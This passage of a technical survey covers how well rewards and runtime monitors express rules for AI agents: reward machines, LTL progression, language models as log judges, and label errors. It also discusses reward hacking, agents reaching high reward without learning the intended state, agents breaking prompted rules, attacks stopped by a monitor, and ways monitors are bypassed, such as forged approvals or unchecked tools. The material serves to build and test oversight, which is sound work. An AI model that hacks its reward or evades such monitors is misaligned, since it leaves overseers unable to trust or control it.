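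*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some simple tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. A task can be defined as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses it if all of those policies earn the highest possible total and every other policy earns less. In the paper's counterexample, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

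Suppose an invoice needs two sign-offs, and the agent can ask either Ann or Bob for each. The company wants two different people to sign. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for asking Ann or Bob first, and a₂ and b₂ the discounted rewards for asking them second.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, then Bob | Yes | a₁ + b₂ |
| Bob, then Ann | Yes | b₁ + a₂ |
| Ann twice | No | a₁ + a₂ |
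| Bob twice | No | b₁ + b₂ |

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals cannot both be higher than both unacceptable ones. This happens because the state at the second sign-off doesn't include who gave the first. Another task with no Markov reward is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

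For any finite environment, developers can use an efficient algorithm by Abel and colleagues to construct a suitable Markov reward for their task or find out in advance that none exists. The algorithm solves a linear program in which all acceptable policies earn the same total reward, and more than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. However, developers have to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

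### No formalism covers everything

There are many alternatives to Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms by the rankings of policies each can produce. These policies choose each action based only on the current state.

LTL and Markov reward each produce rankings that the other cannot. Suppose an agent runs forever and leaks a secret with probability ε at every step. If ε is above zero, a leak is certain to happen eventually, so the LTL objective "never leak" gives the agent a score of 0, whether it leaks on average once in a million steps or every second step. The score is 1 only if ε is exactly zero. A Markov reward of −1 per leak with γ = 0.99 gives an expected total of −100ε, which separates these agents but changes gradually with ε. Scores from Markov rewards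 and reward machines always change continuously with the policy, so they cannot reproduce the LTL objective's jump from 0 to 1.

Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that Markov rewards, reward machines and LTL can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimize in general. They also note that many published reward models take a single transition as input. Such a model has the limits of Markov rewards, however large the network is.

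### Adding memory to the reward

Letting the reward depend on a little history solves the sign-off problem. A reward machine with the states "nobody yet", "Ann" and "Bob" can give a reward only when the second signature comes from a different person. During training, the agent receives the machine's state along with the environment's state. The reward is then Markov with respect to the combined state, so standard algorithms apply.

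Reward machines can recognize only regular languages because they have a finite number of states. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack, a memory that the machine can read and change only at the top. They compare the extended machines with Bester and colleagues' counting reward automata, which have counters instead of a stack. The table orders the machines by expressive power and places each example rule about traces at the lowest level that can express it.

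| Memory beyond a finite set of states | What the machine can express | Rules that need this much |
|---|---|---|
| None (reward machine) | All regular languages | Order, last-setting, even-toggle, key-swap |
| One counter | More, including comparisons of two counts | Budget |
| One stack | All deterministic context-free languages | Return by the same path |
| Two or more counters | Everything a Turing machine can recognize | A block of requests, then equally long blocks of approvals and payments |

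For the budget rule, the counter goes up by one at each approval and down by one at each payment. If a payment arrives when the counter is at zero, the machine moves to a state that never gives reward. The rule about returning by the same path needs a stack. The machine pushes each move onto the stack on the way out. On the way back, it checks that each move reverses the one on top of the stack, then removes that top move.

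More memory makes learning slower because the agent has to learn what to do in every combination of environment state and memory contents. In a log of n events, the budget counter can take at most n + 1 values, but after 20 moves in four directions, a stack can hold any one of 4²⁰ paths, or about a trillion. Often the agent needs to see only part of its memory. To walk back, it needs only the top of the stack, which has five possible values including "empty". Varricchione and colleagues trained agents on this task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. An agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task in all three, while one that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest.

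Another way to add memory is to build rewards from a software engineering language for checking programs while they run, as in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025). Formulas in this language can store values and use them later. The following formula, adapted from one of the paper's examples, requires a block of approvals and then the same number of payments.

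    Start        = Approvals⟨1⟩
    Approvals⟨n⟩ = approve, then Approvals⟨n + 1⟩ or Payments⟨n − 1⟩
    Payments⟨n⟩  = pay, then Payments⟨n − 1⟩ if n > 0

With two approvals, the formula goes from Approvals⟨1⟩ to Approvals⟨2⟩ to Payments⟨1⟩. The first payment leads to Payments⟨0⟩, and the second completes the trace.

Stored values can also be names or amounts, so a formula could require each payment to match the amount of the approval before it. A counting reward automaton can test only whether a counter is zero, so it needs about M separate branches to distinguish "fewer than M approvals" from "M or more". The monitoring language can compare n with M directly. Its exact expressive power is still an open question, so it has no row in the table. A formula can also pass through infinitely many states, and tabular learning algorithms, which store a value for every state, are then no longer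 guaranteed to converge.

### Objectives that no finite amount of training guarantees

A formalism may be able to express an objective that no algorithm can reliably learn to meet. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show that an algorithm in an unknown environment can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after finitely many interactions if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies the LTL formula.

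Their argument uses a pair of environments. An agent has two buttons and wants to reach a goal at some point. One button leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which button is which. An agent that always presses the right button will certainly reach the goal eventually, however small p is. But after N presses, the chance that it has seen either button do anything is at most

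1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For a million presses and a p of one in a billion, this is about 0.1 per cent. In the other 99.9 per cent of cases, the agent can only guess. For any N, training fails if p is small enough, so no amount of training works for every environment. The objective "never reach the dead end" has the same problem.

On endless traces, this result covers the order rule and the last-setting rule, because a first violation can always come later. It does not cover them if every log ends after at most H events, because the first H steps then determine the verdict. Developers can also make an assumption about the environment, such as that p is at least 0.001. If that holds, 3,000 presses are enough to tell which button is which with a probability of about 95 per cent.

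Discounting also makes this kind of guarantee possible. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that an algorithm can learn any computable objective with such a guarantee. For a computable objective, an initial segment of computable length determines the value of the whole trace to any desired precision. Discounted reward qualifies. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes less than 0.005 to a total that can reach 100. The drawback is that a violation at step 1,000 also has almost no effect on the agent's total.

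### A transformer as the reward model

If the company trains a transformer to score the whole trace in a single pass, the limits of Markov reward no longer apply, because the score can depend on the history. But the transformer cannot replace every machine in the table above, and a machine's level in the table does not predict whether the transformer can replace it.

The key-swap rule is at the lowest level, yet a single-pass transformer cannot compute it unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. It can compute the budget rule, which is one level higher. With padding, it can also check the rule about returning by the same path, which only requires comparing each move with the one at the mirrored position. It can also compare three block lengths, although that takes two counters. The highest level includes rules that no algorithm can decide.

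The levels measure how much a machine has to remember when it reads events one at a time, whereas a transformer's single pass is limited by how many steps of computation it can do in sequence. Tracking key swaps takes little memory but requires a long chain of updates. Counting can be done in parallel, even though it needs a lot of memory. The number of states in a reward machine therefore doesn't measure how hard it would be to train a transformer to imitate it.

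The exact design matters too. A softmax transformer with exact sums but no position vectors also fails on the last-setting and even-toggle rules, which are both at the lowest level. It therefore gives some violations the same reward as compliant traces, which can make the reward hackable.

### Reward models with a built-in automaton

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, combine a neural network with an explicit automaton. The network serves as the labelling function. From an image or other raw data, it estimates the probability of each possible event. The automaton keeps a vector with a probability for each of its states and updates it by

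new vector = Σᵢ (probability of event i) × (old vector · Mᵢ),

where Mᵢ is a matrix that describes how event i changes the state. A last matrix turns the state vector into reward.

A neural reward machine can apply a different full matrix for each event, like the state-space models that can follow key swaps. With five states, it can therefore compute the key-swap rule for sequences of any length if the labels are right. It cannot compute the budget rule, because its number of states is fixed.

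Uncertain labels harm this checker as much as wrong labels harm any other even-toggle checker. If the network gives each of ten toggles a probability of only 0.9, the vector assigns "even" a probability of about 0.55, so the reward hardly depends on the true state.

Umili and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world inspired by Minecraft. One task was to visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order. The agent received the automaton for the task but had to learn from rewards what a pickaxe or a door looks like. It did nearly as well as an agent with an ordinary reward machine and a perfect labelling function. An agent with a recurrent network and no automaton usually did much worse, and often settled on a poor strategy early. The reward had to increase as the automaton got closer to completing the task, because a single reward at the end gave the labelling network too little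 information to learn the labels.

Even perfect rewards may not determine the labels. If the task is to visit the pickaxe and the door in any order, a network that mistakes each for the other still predicts every reward correctly. For one group of tasks with five symbols, an average of about 27 of the 3,125 possible ways to reassign the symbols fit all the rewards. Under the company's rule about two different signatures, a network could swap Ann and Bob without affecting the reward. The error would matter only if someone reused the labels for another rule, such as "Ann signs first".

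### Whether the agent learns the state

An agent trained with a reward machine usually observes the machine's state, which can be essential for learning. Donnelly and colleagues trained two agents to visit a fixed sequence of letters on a grid. The agent that observed the state of the reward formula learned the task. The other, from an earlier framework, received rewards from the same specification but did not observe its state, and it did not learn the task reliably. A transformer that outputs only a score also provides no state, so the agent has to infer it from the history.

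*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether agents do this. Each task has a hidden finite automaton that reads one symbol per step. The agent chooses the symbol with probability c, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees all the symbols, whether it controls the current step, and how much time is left, but never the automaton's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts at the end and 0 otherwise. The setup resembles having to leave a switch toggled an even number of times while other people also use it.

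Because the automaton is known to the experimenter, the best possible success rate can be calculated backwards from the end. Let V(q, r) be the best chance of success from state q with r steps left, and let δ(q, a) be the state that follows q after symbol a. V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others, and

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · averageₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1).

In the parity task, the automaton accepts if the number of 1s is even. The agent controls the last step with probability 0.5. When it does, it can always make the number even, and otherwise it succeeds half the time, so the best success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this optimum. Random play succeeds half the time, so its normalized reward is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

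A second measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the automaton's true state from the agent's internal activations. Its score is 0 if it does no better than always guessing the most common state and 1 if it is always right.

Allchin also trained networks directly on the correct states, without reinforcement learning, to find out what each architecture can represent. On parity, a recurrent network reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on sequences four times longer than those in training. A transformer got 0.54 on longer sequences, which is about chance. The main experiments use the recurrent network so that the architecture cannot be the reason for a failure.

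This network did not always learn the state from reward alone. With A2C, a weak learning algorithm, its normalized reward on parity was 0.66, no better than random play, and the probe recovered almost nothing of the state. Five times as much training did not help. On a task that requires the remainder of a binary number after division by 3, the longer training raised the normalized reward from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe recovered the state better too. PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached about 0.80 on parity, but the probe only partly recovered the state.

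### Automata that never forget

In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same state. The automata for the even-toggle rule and the key-swap rule have this property, so every early event continues to matter. The last-setting automaton lacks it, because a grant leads to "permitted" from both "permitted" and "not permitted".

Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states, selecting them so that both kinds were well represented, and trained five agents on each with PPO. An automaton fails the probe if its five agents' average score is below 0.5.

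| Result | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the probe | 86 | 20 |
| Passes, but normalized reward is below 0.85 | 8 | 13 |
| Passes, with normalized reward of at least 0.85 | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 103 | 50 |

Networks trained directly on the states of these automata tracked them almost perfectly. The pattern does not depend much on the details of the probe. With a more powerful classifier, 103 of the 106 failures remained, and permutation automata were still much more likely to fail at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7.

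An agent can in principle earn a high reward without tracking the intended state, for example by reacting only to recent symbols. This failure would worry an overseer most, because the agent would look competent until conditions changed. It was rare in this experiment. Of the 106 automata that failed the probe, only 2 had a normalized reward of 0.85 or more, and the median was 0.48. Most agents that had not learned the state also performed badly, which an overseer could notice without a probe.

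However, a low reward can have different causes, which the reward alone does not distinguish. On a task where the sequence must end in 1000, the normalized reward was only 0.41 even though the probe could decode the state well, so that agent needs to learn to act better on the state. On an automaton for checking barcodes, the reward was also far from the optimum, but the probe could not decode the state at all, so that agent has yet to learn the state itself.

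Allchin suggests that permutation automata are hard because random events separate early actions from the final reward. On parity, a single random symbol later in the sequence makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent does not yet react to later symbols, the learning signal for an action with s steps after it shrinks at least as fast as

(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ,

up to a constant factor. Here σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 the bound halves at every step. For the key-swap rule with ten equally likely swaps, σ works out at 0.5. The bound then falls by a quarter at every step, to about 0.3 per cent after 20 swaps. This is not a proof that learning is impossible, because an agent that reacts to later events can escape the bound.

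A single independent researcher ran the experiments, mostly with networks of about 63,000 parameters and automata of at most 11 states. A failed probe shows that the classifiers tested could not read the state, but the network may still contain the information. The property also does not predict the failures of the 20 other automata, and it may be uncommon in ordinary business processes. Allchin extracted automata from seven real logs, covering procurement, loans, building permits and other areas. None was a permutation automaton, and the agents could learn all of them.

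In a preliminary version with Qwen2.5 language models, which had to act without writing out any reasoning, Allchin found no case of high reward without a readable state. The pretrained models already represented part of the state on short sequences before any reinforcement learning. In one set of six runs, five came close to the best achievable reward, but none stayed there, and four of them then fell below random play. Allchin probed two of the collapsed models and could still read the state in both.

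Occasionally showing the agent the state can help a great deal. On a task that requires the remainder after division by 5, Allchin added an extra symbol at each step that revealed the true state 10 per cent of the time and was noise otherwise. The normalized reward rose from about 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe could read much more of the state. Adding an action that leaves the state unchanged raised the reward to 0.89. For the even-toggle rule, a company could get a similar effect by logging the switch's position from time to time.

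## Monitors that watch a system while it runs

Rewards shape an agent during training, but once the agent is at work, the company needs a monitor that raises an alarm while there is still time to step in. Every monitor, whether a neural network or an ordinary program, has to judge a trace after seeing only its beginning.

### What a finite prefix can settle

A safety rule is one whose violations always become final at some point. The last-setting rule and the budget rule are safety rules, because no later event can repair a restricted action that lacked permission or a payment that exceeded the budget. A liveness rule, such as "every invoice leads to a payment at some later point", is one that no finite beginning of a trace can break. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about endless traces is equivalent to a safety rule and a liveness rule joined by "and", and only a violation of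 the safety part can justify an alarm.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore gave monitors three verdicts, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, put on a new mathematical footing. After a finite sequence of events, the verdict is

- "satisfied" if every endless continuation meets the rule,
- "violated" if every endless continuation breaks it, and
- "undecided" otherwise.

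The order rule can produce all three verdicts. It is permanently satisfied if an approval comes before any payment, and permanently violated if a payment comes first. As long as the log contains only log-ins, the verdict is undecided.

A monitor's verdict on the invoice rule is always undecided, however powerful the monitor is. In LTL the rule is □(Invoice → ◇Pay), where □ means "at every point from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later point". Whatever the log contains so far, it could continue with endless invoices and no payments, which would break the rule, or with endless payments and no invoices, which would meet it.

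A deadline solves this problem. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) study formulas whose operators can have time limits. They show that a monitor can detect every violation if each "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. To apply this test, we write out ◇ψ as "true until ψ" and □ψ as ¬(true until ¬ψ). In the invoice rule, the "until" inside ◇ stands under two negations, so the rule fails the test. If payment has to come within 30 days, that "until" has a time limit, so the test no longer applies to it and the monitor can raise the alarm on day 31.

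For some rules, a verdict is possible at first but can become impossible as the system runs. Take the rule "either the second event is an approval, or audits keep recurring forever". If the second event is an approval, the rule is satisfied for good. If it is anything else, no later event can settle whether the rule holds. Bauer and colleagues call a beginning that rules out a verdict "ugly", and they count a rule as monitorable only if it has no ugly beginnings.

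Business logs do end, though the end point may be unknown while the monitor is running. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, use four verdicts for such logs: currently satisfied, currently violated, permanently satisfied and permanently violated. Each verdict gives the result if the log ended now. The result is permanent if no later events could change it, and current if they could. The same definitions work for rules outside LTL.

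| Rule | Verdict as the log grows |
|---|---|
| Order | Currently satisfied, until the first approval or payment makes the verdict permanent |
| Last-setting, budget | Currently satisfied until the first violation, then permanently violated |
| Even-toggle | Changes at every toggle |
| Key-swap | Currently satisfied whenever the first holder has the master key, otherwise currently violated |
| Every invoice leads to a payment | Currently violated while an invoice is waiting, otherwise currently satisfied |

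For the last three rows, a verdict before the end of the log only shows whether the rule is satisfied so far. A company that wants early alarms has to rewrite these rules, for example by requiring the switch to return to its original position within an hour of each change.

### One bit for each operator

A monitor for a past-time formula needs very little memory, because the truth of "since" at one event follows from what was true at the event before. Let S stand for "¬Revoke since Grant", which means that permission is in force. Then S holds at event i if

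- event i − 1 was a grant, or
- event i − 1 was not a revocation and S held there.

The monitor stores S and a second bit, V, which changes to 1 when a restricted action occurs while S is 0. In the following trace, the fifth event breaks the last-setting rule.

| Event | log in | grant | act | revoke | act | grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (permission in force) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
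| V (violation so far) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

S is still 1 at the revocation because "since" covers only earlier events. A longer formula needs one bit for each temporal operator, so the memory required depends on the formula and not on the length of the log. A hard-attention transformer computes the same S by searching the whole log for the latest event that set it, while the monitor, like a state-space model, doesn't need to reread earlier events.

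### Rewriting the remaining obligation

LTL progression monitors formulas about the future by rewriting the formula after each event into one that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. To progress □ψ, for example, the monitor works out what ψ still requires after the current event and keeps □ψ for later. The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula becomes "true" and "violated" if it becomes "false".

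The last-setting rule first has to be put in terms of the future. Let Wait stand for "no restricted action until the next grant", which also holds if neither ever comes. The rule is then

Wait ∧ □(Revoke → Wait).

Wait becomes true at a grant and false at a restricted action, and any other event leaves it as it is. The second part, Watch for short, always stays in place and adds a new Wait after each revocation. On the same six events, progression gives these results:

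| Event | Obligation for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|
| (start) | Wait ∧ Watch |
| log in | Wait ∧ Watch |
| grant | Watch |
| act | Watch |
| revoke | Wait ∧ Watch |
| act | false |
| grant | false |

The three different obligations are the three states of the rule's automaton: "not permitted", "permitted" and "violated". Progression produces them without anyone building the automaton in advance.

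Progression works only if the monitor simplifies formulas as it runs. Two revocations in a row produce Wait ∧ Wait ∧ Watch, and without simplification the formula would grow with every further revocation. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives exactly the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues if the monitor recognizes every formula that is always true or always false. A simple monitor may be late to detect that "the next event is a payment, or the next event is not a payment" is always true. Recognizing all such formulas can be slow, and in rare cases the formulas grow exponentially even with ordinary simplification.

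Building the automaton first also has a drawback, because its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Companies often monitor dozens of rules joined by "and", which makes the formulas long. In experiments by Winkler and colleagues, progression handled 18 per cent more test cases than the automaton method, which ran out of time on large formulas. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. Running the two in parallel handled about 30 per cent more cases than the automaton alone.

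### Rules the specification language cannot state

A monitor that follows its formula exactly can still be useless if the formula cannot express the intended rule. Monitors that use LTL have the same limits as hard-attention transformers, so they cannot check the budget, even-toggle or key-swap rules.

Rates cause a similar problem. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that past-time LTL has no numerical operations and so cannot directly state a limit on a rate over a rolling window. The limit "at most 5 per cent of the last 1,000 events are payments" still has a finite encoding, because the monitor can keep one bit for each of those events. No finite encoding exists if the window is the last 24 hours and the number of events in a day is unlimited. A transformer that counts can do better on some rates. For example, a 5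 per cent limit over the whole log is the single C-RASP comparison 20 × payments ≤ events.

Even metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and quantifiers over objects to LTL, cannot express some rules about paths. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring a simulated agent that organizes medical evacuations. One rule, much like the leak-path rule, forbids any open route from a casualty record to an unauthorized computer. The paper shows that no single formula in this logic expresses the rule for graphs of every size. The logic's temporal operators relate different moments, but they do not help a formula follow a path within one moment.

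A formula can list all the possible paths in a known graph, but the list goes out of date if the agent opens a new channel. A formula written for any graph with at most, say, 50 nodes would still work after that change, but someone has to fix the maximum in advance. Logics with recursion don't have this limit. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues left the temporal logic as it is and ran a separate shortest-path search on the current graph.

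Their monitor tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and lets the agent carry it out only if the action breaks no rule there. In each of two military scenarios, all nine prepared attacks succeeded without the monitor. When the monitor combined checks of routes, event order and text, it stopped all the attacks and blocked no harmless sequence. With only one or two of these checks, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded.

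These limits are less of a problem than a network's because they are easier to notice. A developer who tries to write the budget rule in LTL finds out at once that it doesn't work, and can switch to a counter or an ordinary program. A network that cannot compute the rule still returns a verdict for every log, so the developer may not realize that some verdicts are wrong.

### Language models as judges of logs

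Many developers skip formal specifications and ask a language model whether a log breaks the rules. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared this approach with TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), in which a language model serves only as the labelling function and LTL progression determines the verdict.

Several language models acted as agents in three text environments. Their prompts contained the rules, but the agents sometimes broke them.

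| Environment | Task | Rules | Example of a rule | Accuracy of models' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 4 | Examine each item in the step after taking it | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature | 5 | Measure substance B before putting it in a box | 98–99% |

The auditing models ranged from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As judges, they read the log and the rules in English and had to report every violation at the step where it occurred. Some judges also received one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule. Others received those examples and a correct list of the basic statements that were true at each step. Alamdari and colleagues scored each method over 40 runs by F1, which combines the share of reported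 violations that were real with the share of real violations that were reported.

TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it beat the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, so recognizing individual events cannot have been their only difficulty.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose them by reading an English rule differently from the person who translated it into LTL. For instance, this version of TRAC starts a rule afresh after each violation, but a judge might reasonably treat the rule as permanently broken.

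A further set of experiments avoids most of this ambiguity. Alamdari and colleagues generated random traces in which each step describes an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, so labelling is trivial. A model had to classify each whole trace as meeting a condition or not. The simple condition was "A occurs at some point, and B occurs later". The complex one allowed 16 different sequences of events, all ending with the same event. Half the traces met the condition, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Each setting used 40 samples for each of 10 random seeds.

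| What increased | Simple condition | Complex condition |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models declined from about 10 steps and fell almost to chance; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined as well; smaller ones fell to chance |
| Number of conditions to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined clearly | Frontier models declined as well |
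| Number of objects described at each step | Smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined as well |

Rewording the condition did not reliably help, and neither did adding the LTL formula to the prompt.

Some of these factors changed together. Traces got longer as the distance grew, so the first row does not separate the effect of distance from that of length. In the second row, the distance between events in the complex condition rose from about 23 steps with one condition to 117 with five, then fell to 40 with twenty. Distance may therefore explain part of the early decline. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

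### Whether expressive power explains the decline

The theorems about transformers do not explain these results. "A occurs, and B occurs later" is P(B ∧ P A) when read from the end of the trace, so it belongs to the past-only fragment of LTL. So does the complex condition, since it only joins such sequences with "or". Softmax transformers with global attention can check both conditions at any distance, given enough layers. Li and Cotterell's small trained transformers handled rules from this fragment without mistakes.

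The judges may also have had more than a single pass, since models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro can write out reasoning before they answer. That would lift the limit further. The study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, or one architecture with another.

Expressive power could matter more for some rules in the truck environment. "Load a package only into a free area" has the same back-and-forth structure as the last-setting rule, since loading and unloading can alternate forever. A softmax transformer without position vectors cannot check it at every length. But even when the judges received correct labels, and so no longer had to work out which areas were free, their scores did not reliably improve. Most of the other truck rules, such as the order of two deliveries or "load package 1 at most once", are in the past-only fragment anyway.

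A more likely explanation is that language models don't learn from general training to apply an unfamiliar rule to a thousand lines of text as reliably as a purpose-built checker does. That would be a failure of learning of the kind seen with parity, and better training could reduce it. Whatever the cause, a company choosing a monitor today can use a few lines of ordinary code to do this part of the job without error.

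### Acting before the violation

A monitor that detects a leaked secret only after the leak can't prevent it, so Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC to look ahead. The extended monitor samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps and estimates the risk as the share of samples that break a rule. If two out of five do, the estimate is 40 per cent. The monitor intervenes when the estimate reaches a chosen threshold.

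They tried three ways of stepping in:

- drawing five possible outputs from the agent and using the one with the fewest predicted violations
- adding the remaining obligation to the agent's prompt in plain English, such as "no restricted action until the next grant"
- replacing the agent's next action with one from a copy of the same model that has instructions to follow the rules but no task to complete

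With 40 runs per method, at least one of the three methods reduced violations in every combination of model and environment, and the agents earned about as much reward on their tasks as before. The size of the reduction varied with the model and the environment. Since the result shows only that some method helped in each combination, a company would need to test which one suits its own agent before relying on it.

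The method also depends on representative samples. An agent that leaks a secret once in 10,000 runs will almost never do so in a handful of samples.

### What one wrong label does

Dividing the work between a labelling network and an exact monitor removes errors of temporal reasoning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never reports a violation that some continuation could still avoid, provided the labels are perfect. If they aren't, the guarantee fails, and how long an error lasts depends on which event it affects.

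In the six-event trace from before, suppose the labeller mistakes one event for a log-in:

| True event | log in | grant | act | revoke | act | grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation if it misses the first grant | Wait ∧ Watch | Wait ∧ Watch | false | false | false | false |
| Obligation if it misses the revocation | Wait ∧ Watch | Watch | Watch | Watch | Watch | Watch |

If the monitor misses the grant, it raises a false alarm at the third event. That verdict is permanent, so the real violation at the fifth event doesn't change it. If the monitor misses the revocation, it detects neither the real violation nor its own mistake.

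Permanent verdicts are especially vulnerable to false alarms. One rule in TextWorld forbids the agent to drop anything. If the labeller wrongly detects a drop in 1 per cent of actions, independently, a log of 200 harmless actions has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of ending with the verdict "violated". Alamdari and colleagues therefore used the version of TRAC that starts the rule again after each violation. But if the monitor misses a grant and raises a false alarm, it restarts in the state "not permitted", and every further restricted action sets off another false alarm until it detects a new grant.

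Many wrong labels are harmless because, for example, missing a second revocation doesn't change the obligation if the permission is already revoked. This may help explain how TRAC beat the judges in the truck environment with only 78 per cent of its labels right. All six labelling models scored within two points of one another there, which suggests that the errors had a common cause rather than coming from weak models. A possible cause is that some statements, such as whether an area of the truck is free, depend on earlier actions, while the labelling prompt was about the current one.

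### Labels with a known error rate

If labels will sometimes be wrong, it helps to know how often. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for robots that see through a camera. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and similar scenes get nearby vectors. A statement such as "the gripper is empty" counts as true if the current vector is within distance ε of the vector for some reference image. LTL operators then combine these statements as usual.

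In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. At the fourth step, when the robot has grasped an object, the monitor correctly reports that the gripper is no longer empty.

ε is chosen by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the distances are distributed. The method takes the largest distance at which the statement was true in each of n recorded runs with known labels, and sets ε to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th smallest of these n distances. With 99 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. In a new run of the same kind, there is then at least a 90 per cent probability that the monitor detects the statement at every step where it is true.

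In a simulated driving task, this choice of ε raised the share of true cases that the monitor recognized from 83 to 93 per cent, compared with a threshold chosen for the best F1, but lowered the share of its positive labels that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent. On video of real robots, the method reached an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.39 for a small vision-language model. It got the order of the phases right in four of five episodes and failed in the one whose phases looked too much alike.

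The guarantee covers one statement at a time, but a rule usually combines several. If a rule uses three statements and each has a 10 per cent chance of going unrecognized at some point in a run, the chance that at least one goes unrecognized could be as high as 30 per cent.

Which kind of error is safer also depends on the statement. For the last-setting rule, a monitor should err towards detecting restricted actions and revocations, since missing either can hide a violation. It should err towards missing grants, because a falsely detected grant makes a forbidden action look permitted. A threshold that accepts doubtful grants to catch nearly every real one would therefore make the monitor less safe.

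The guarantee also holds only for runs of the same kind as those used to choose ε, and training an agent against the monitor would change the agent's runs.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use a simpler safeguard and track where each verdict came from. If a verdict rests on a guess, such as a list of suspicious words matched against a free-text field, the monitor can report only "presumably violated". The operator decides in advance whether to block actions with that verdict or pass them to a person. The word list has no measured error rate, so people can see that the verdict is uncertain but not how likely it is to be wrong.

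Even a monitor with perfect labels misses events that never reach it. In one test by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, three of the agent's tools could place records in forbidden locations without triggering the check on routes. In another, a forged authorization satisfied a rule that should have stopped the agent. Before relying on such a monitor, a company has to list every tool that can move data or money and make sure the agent cannot write its own approvals into the log.

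## Proving that a network obeys a rule

Characterizations show what a design can check, and they also help examine a particular trained network. If its weights translate into a formula, a logic solver can search for an input on which the network breaks a rule. If no such input exists, the solver can sometimes prove that for inputs of every size.

### From weights to a counterexample

Suppose a small graph network should raise an alarm at every unaudited program with links to at least two secret stores. After training, its first layer computes p, q and r at each node, and its second layer computes the alarm, again with σ(z) = min(max(0, z), 1):

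- p = σ(number of secret neighbours − 1)
- q = σ(number of audited neighbours)
- r = σ(own Audited label)
- alarm = σ(p − q − r)

All the weights are whole numbers, so σ(z) is 1 if z is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. This makes the translation into graded modal logic easy. The entry p becomes ◇≥2 Secret, q becomes ◇≥1 Audited, and r becomes Audited. The alarm is 1 only if p is 1 and the other two are 0, which gives

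Alarm = ◇≥2 Secret ∧ ¬◇≥1 Audited ∧ ¬Audited.

The condition that the network should detect is

Violation = ◇≥2 Secret ∧ ¬Audited.

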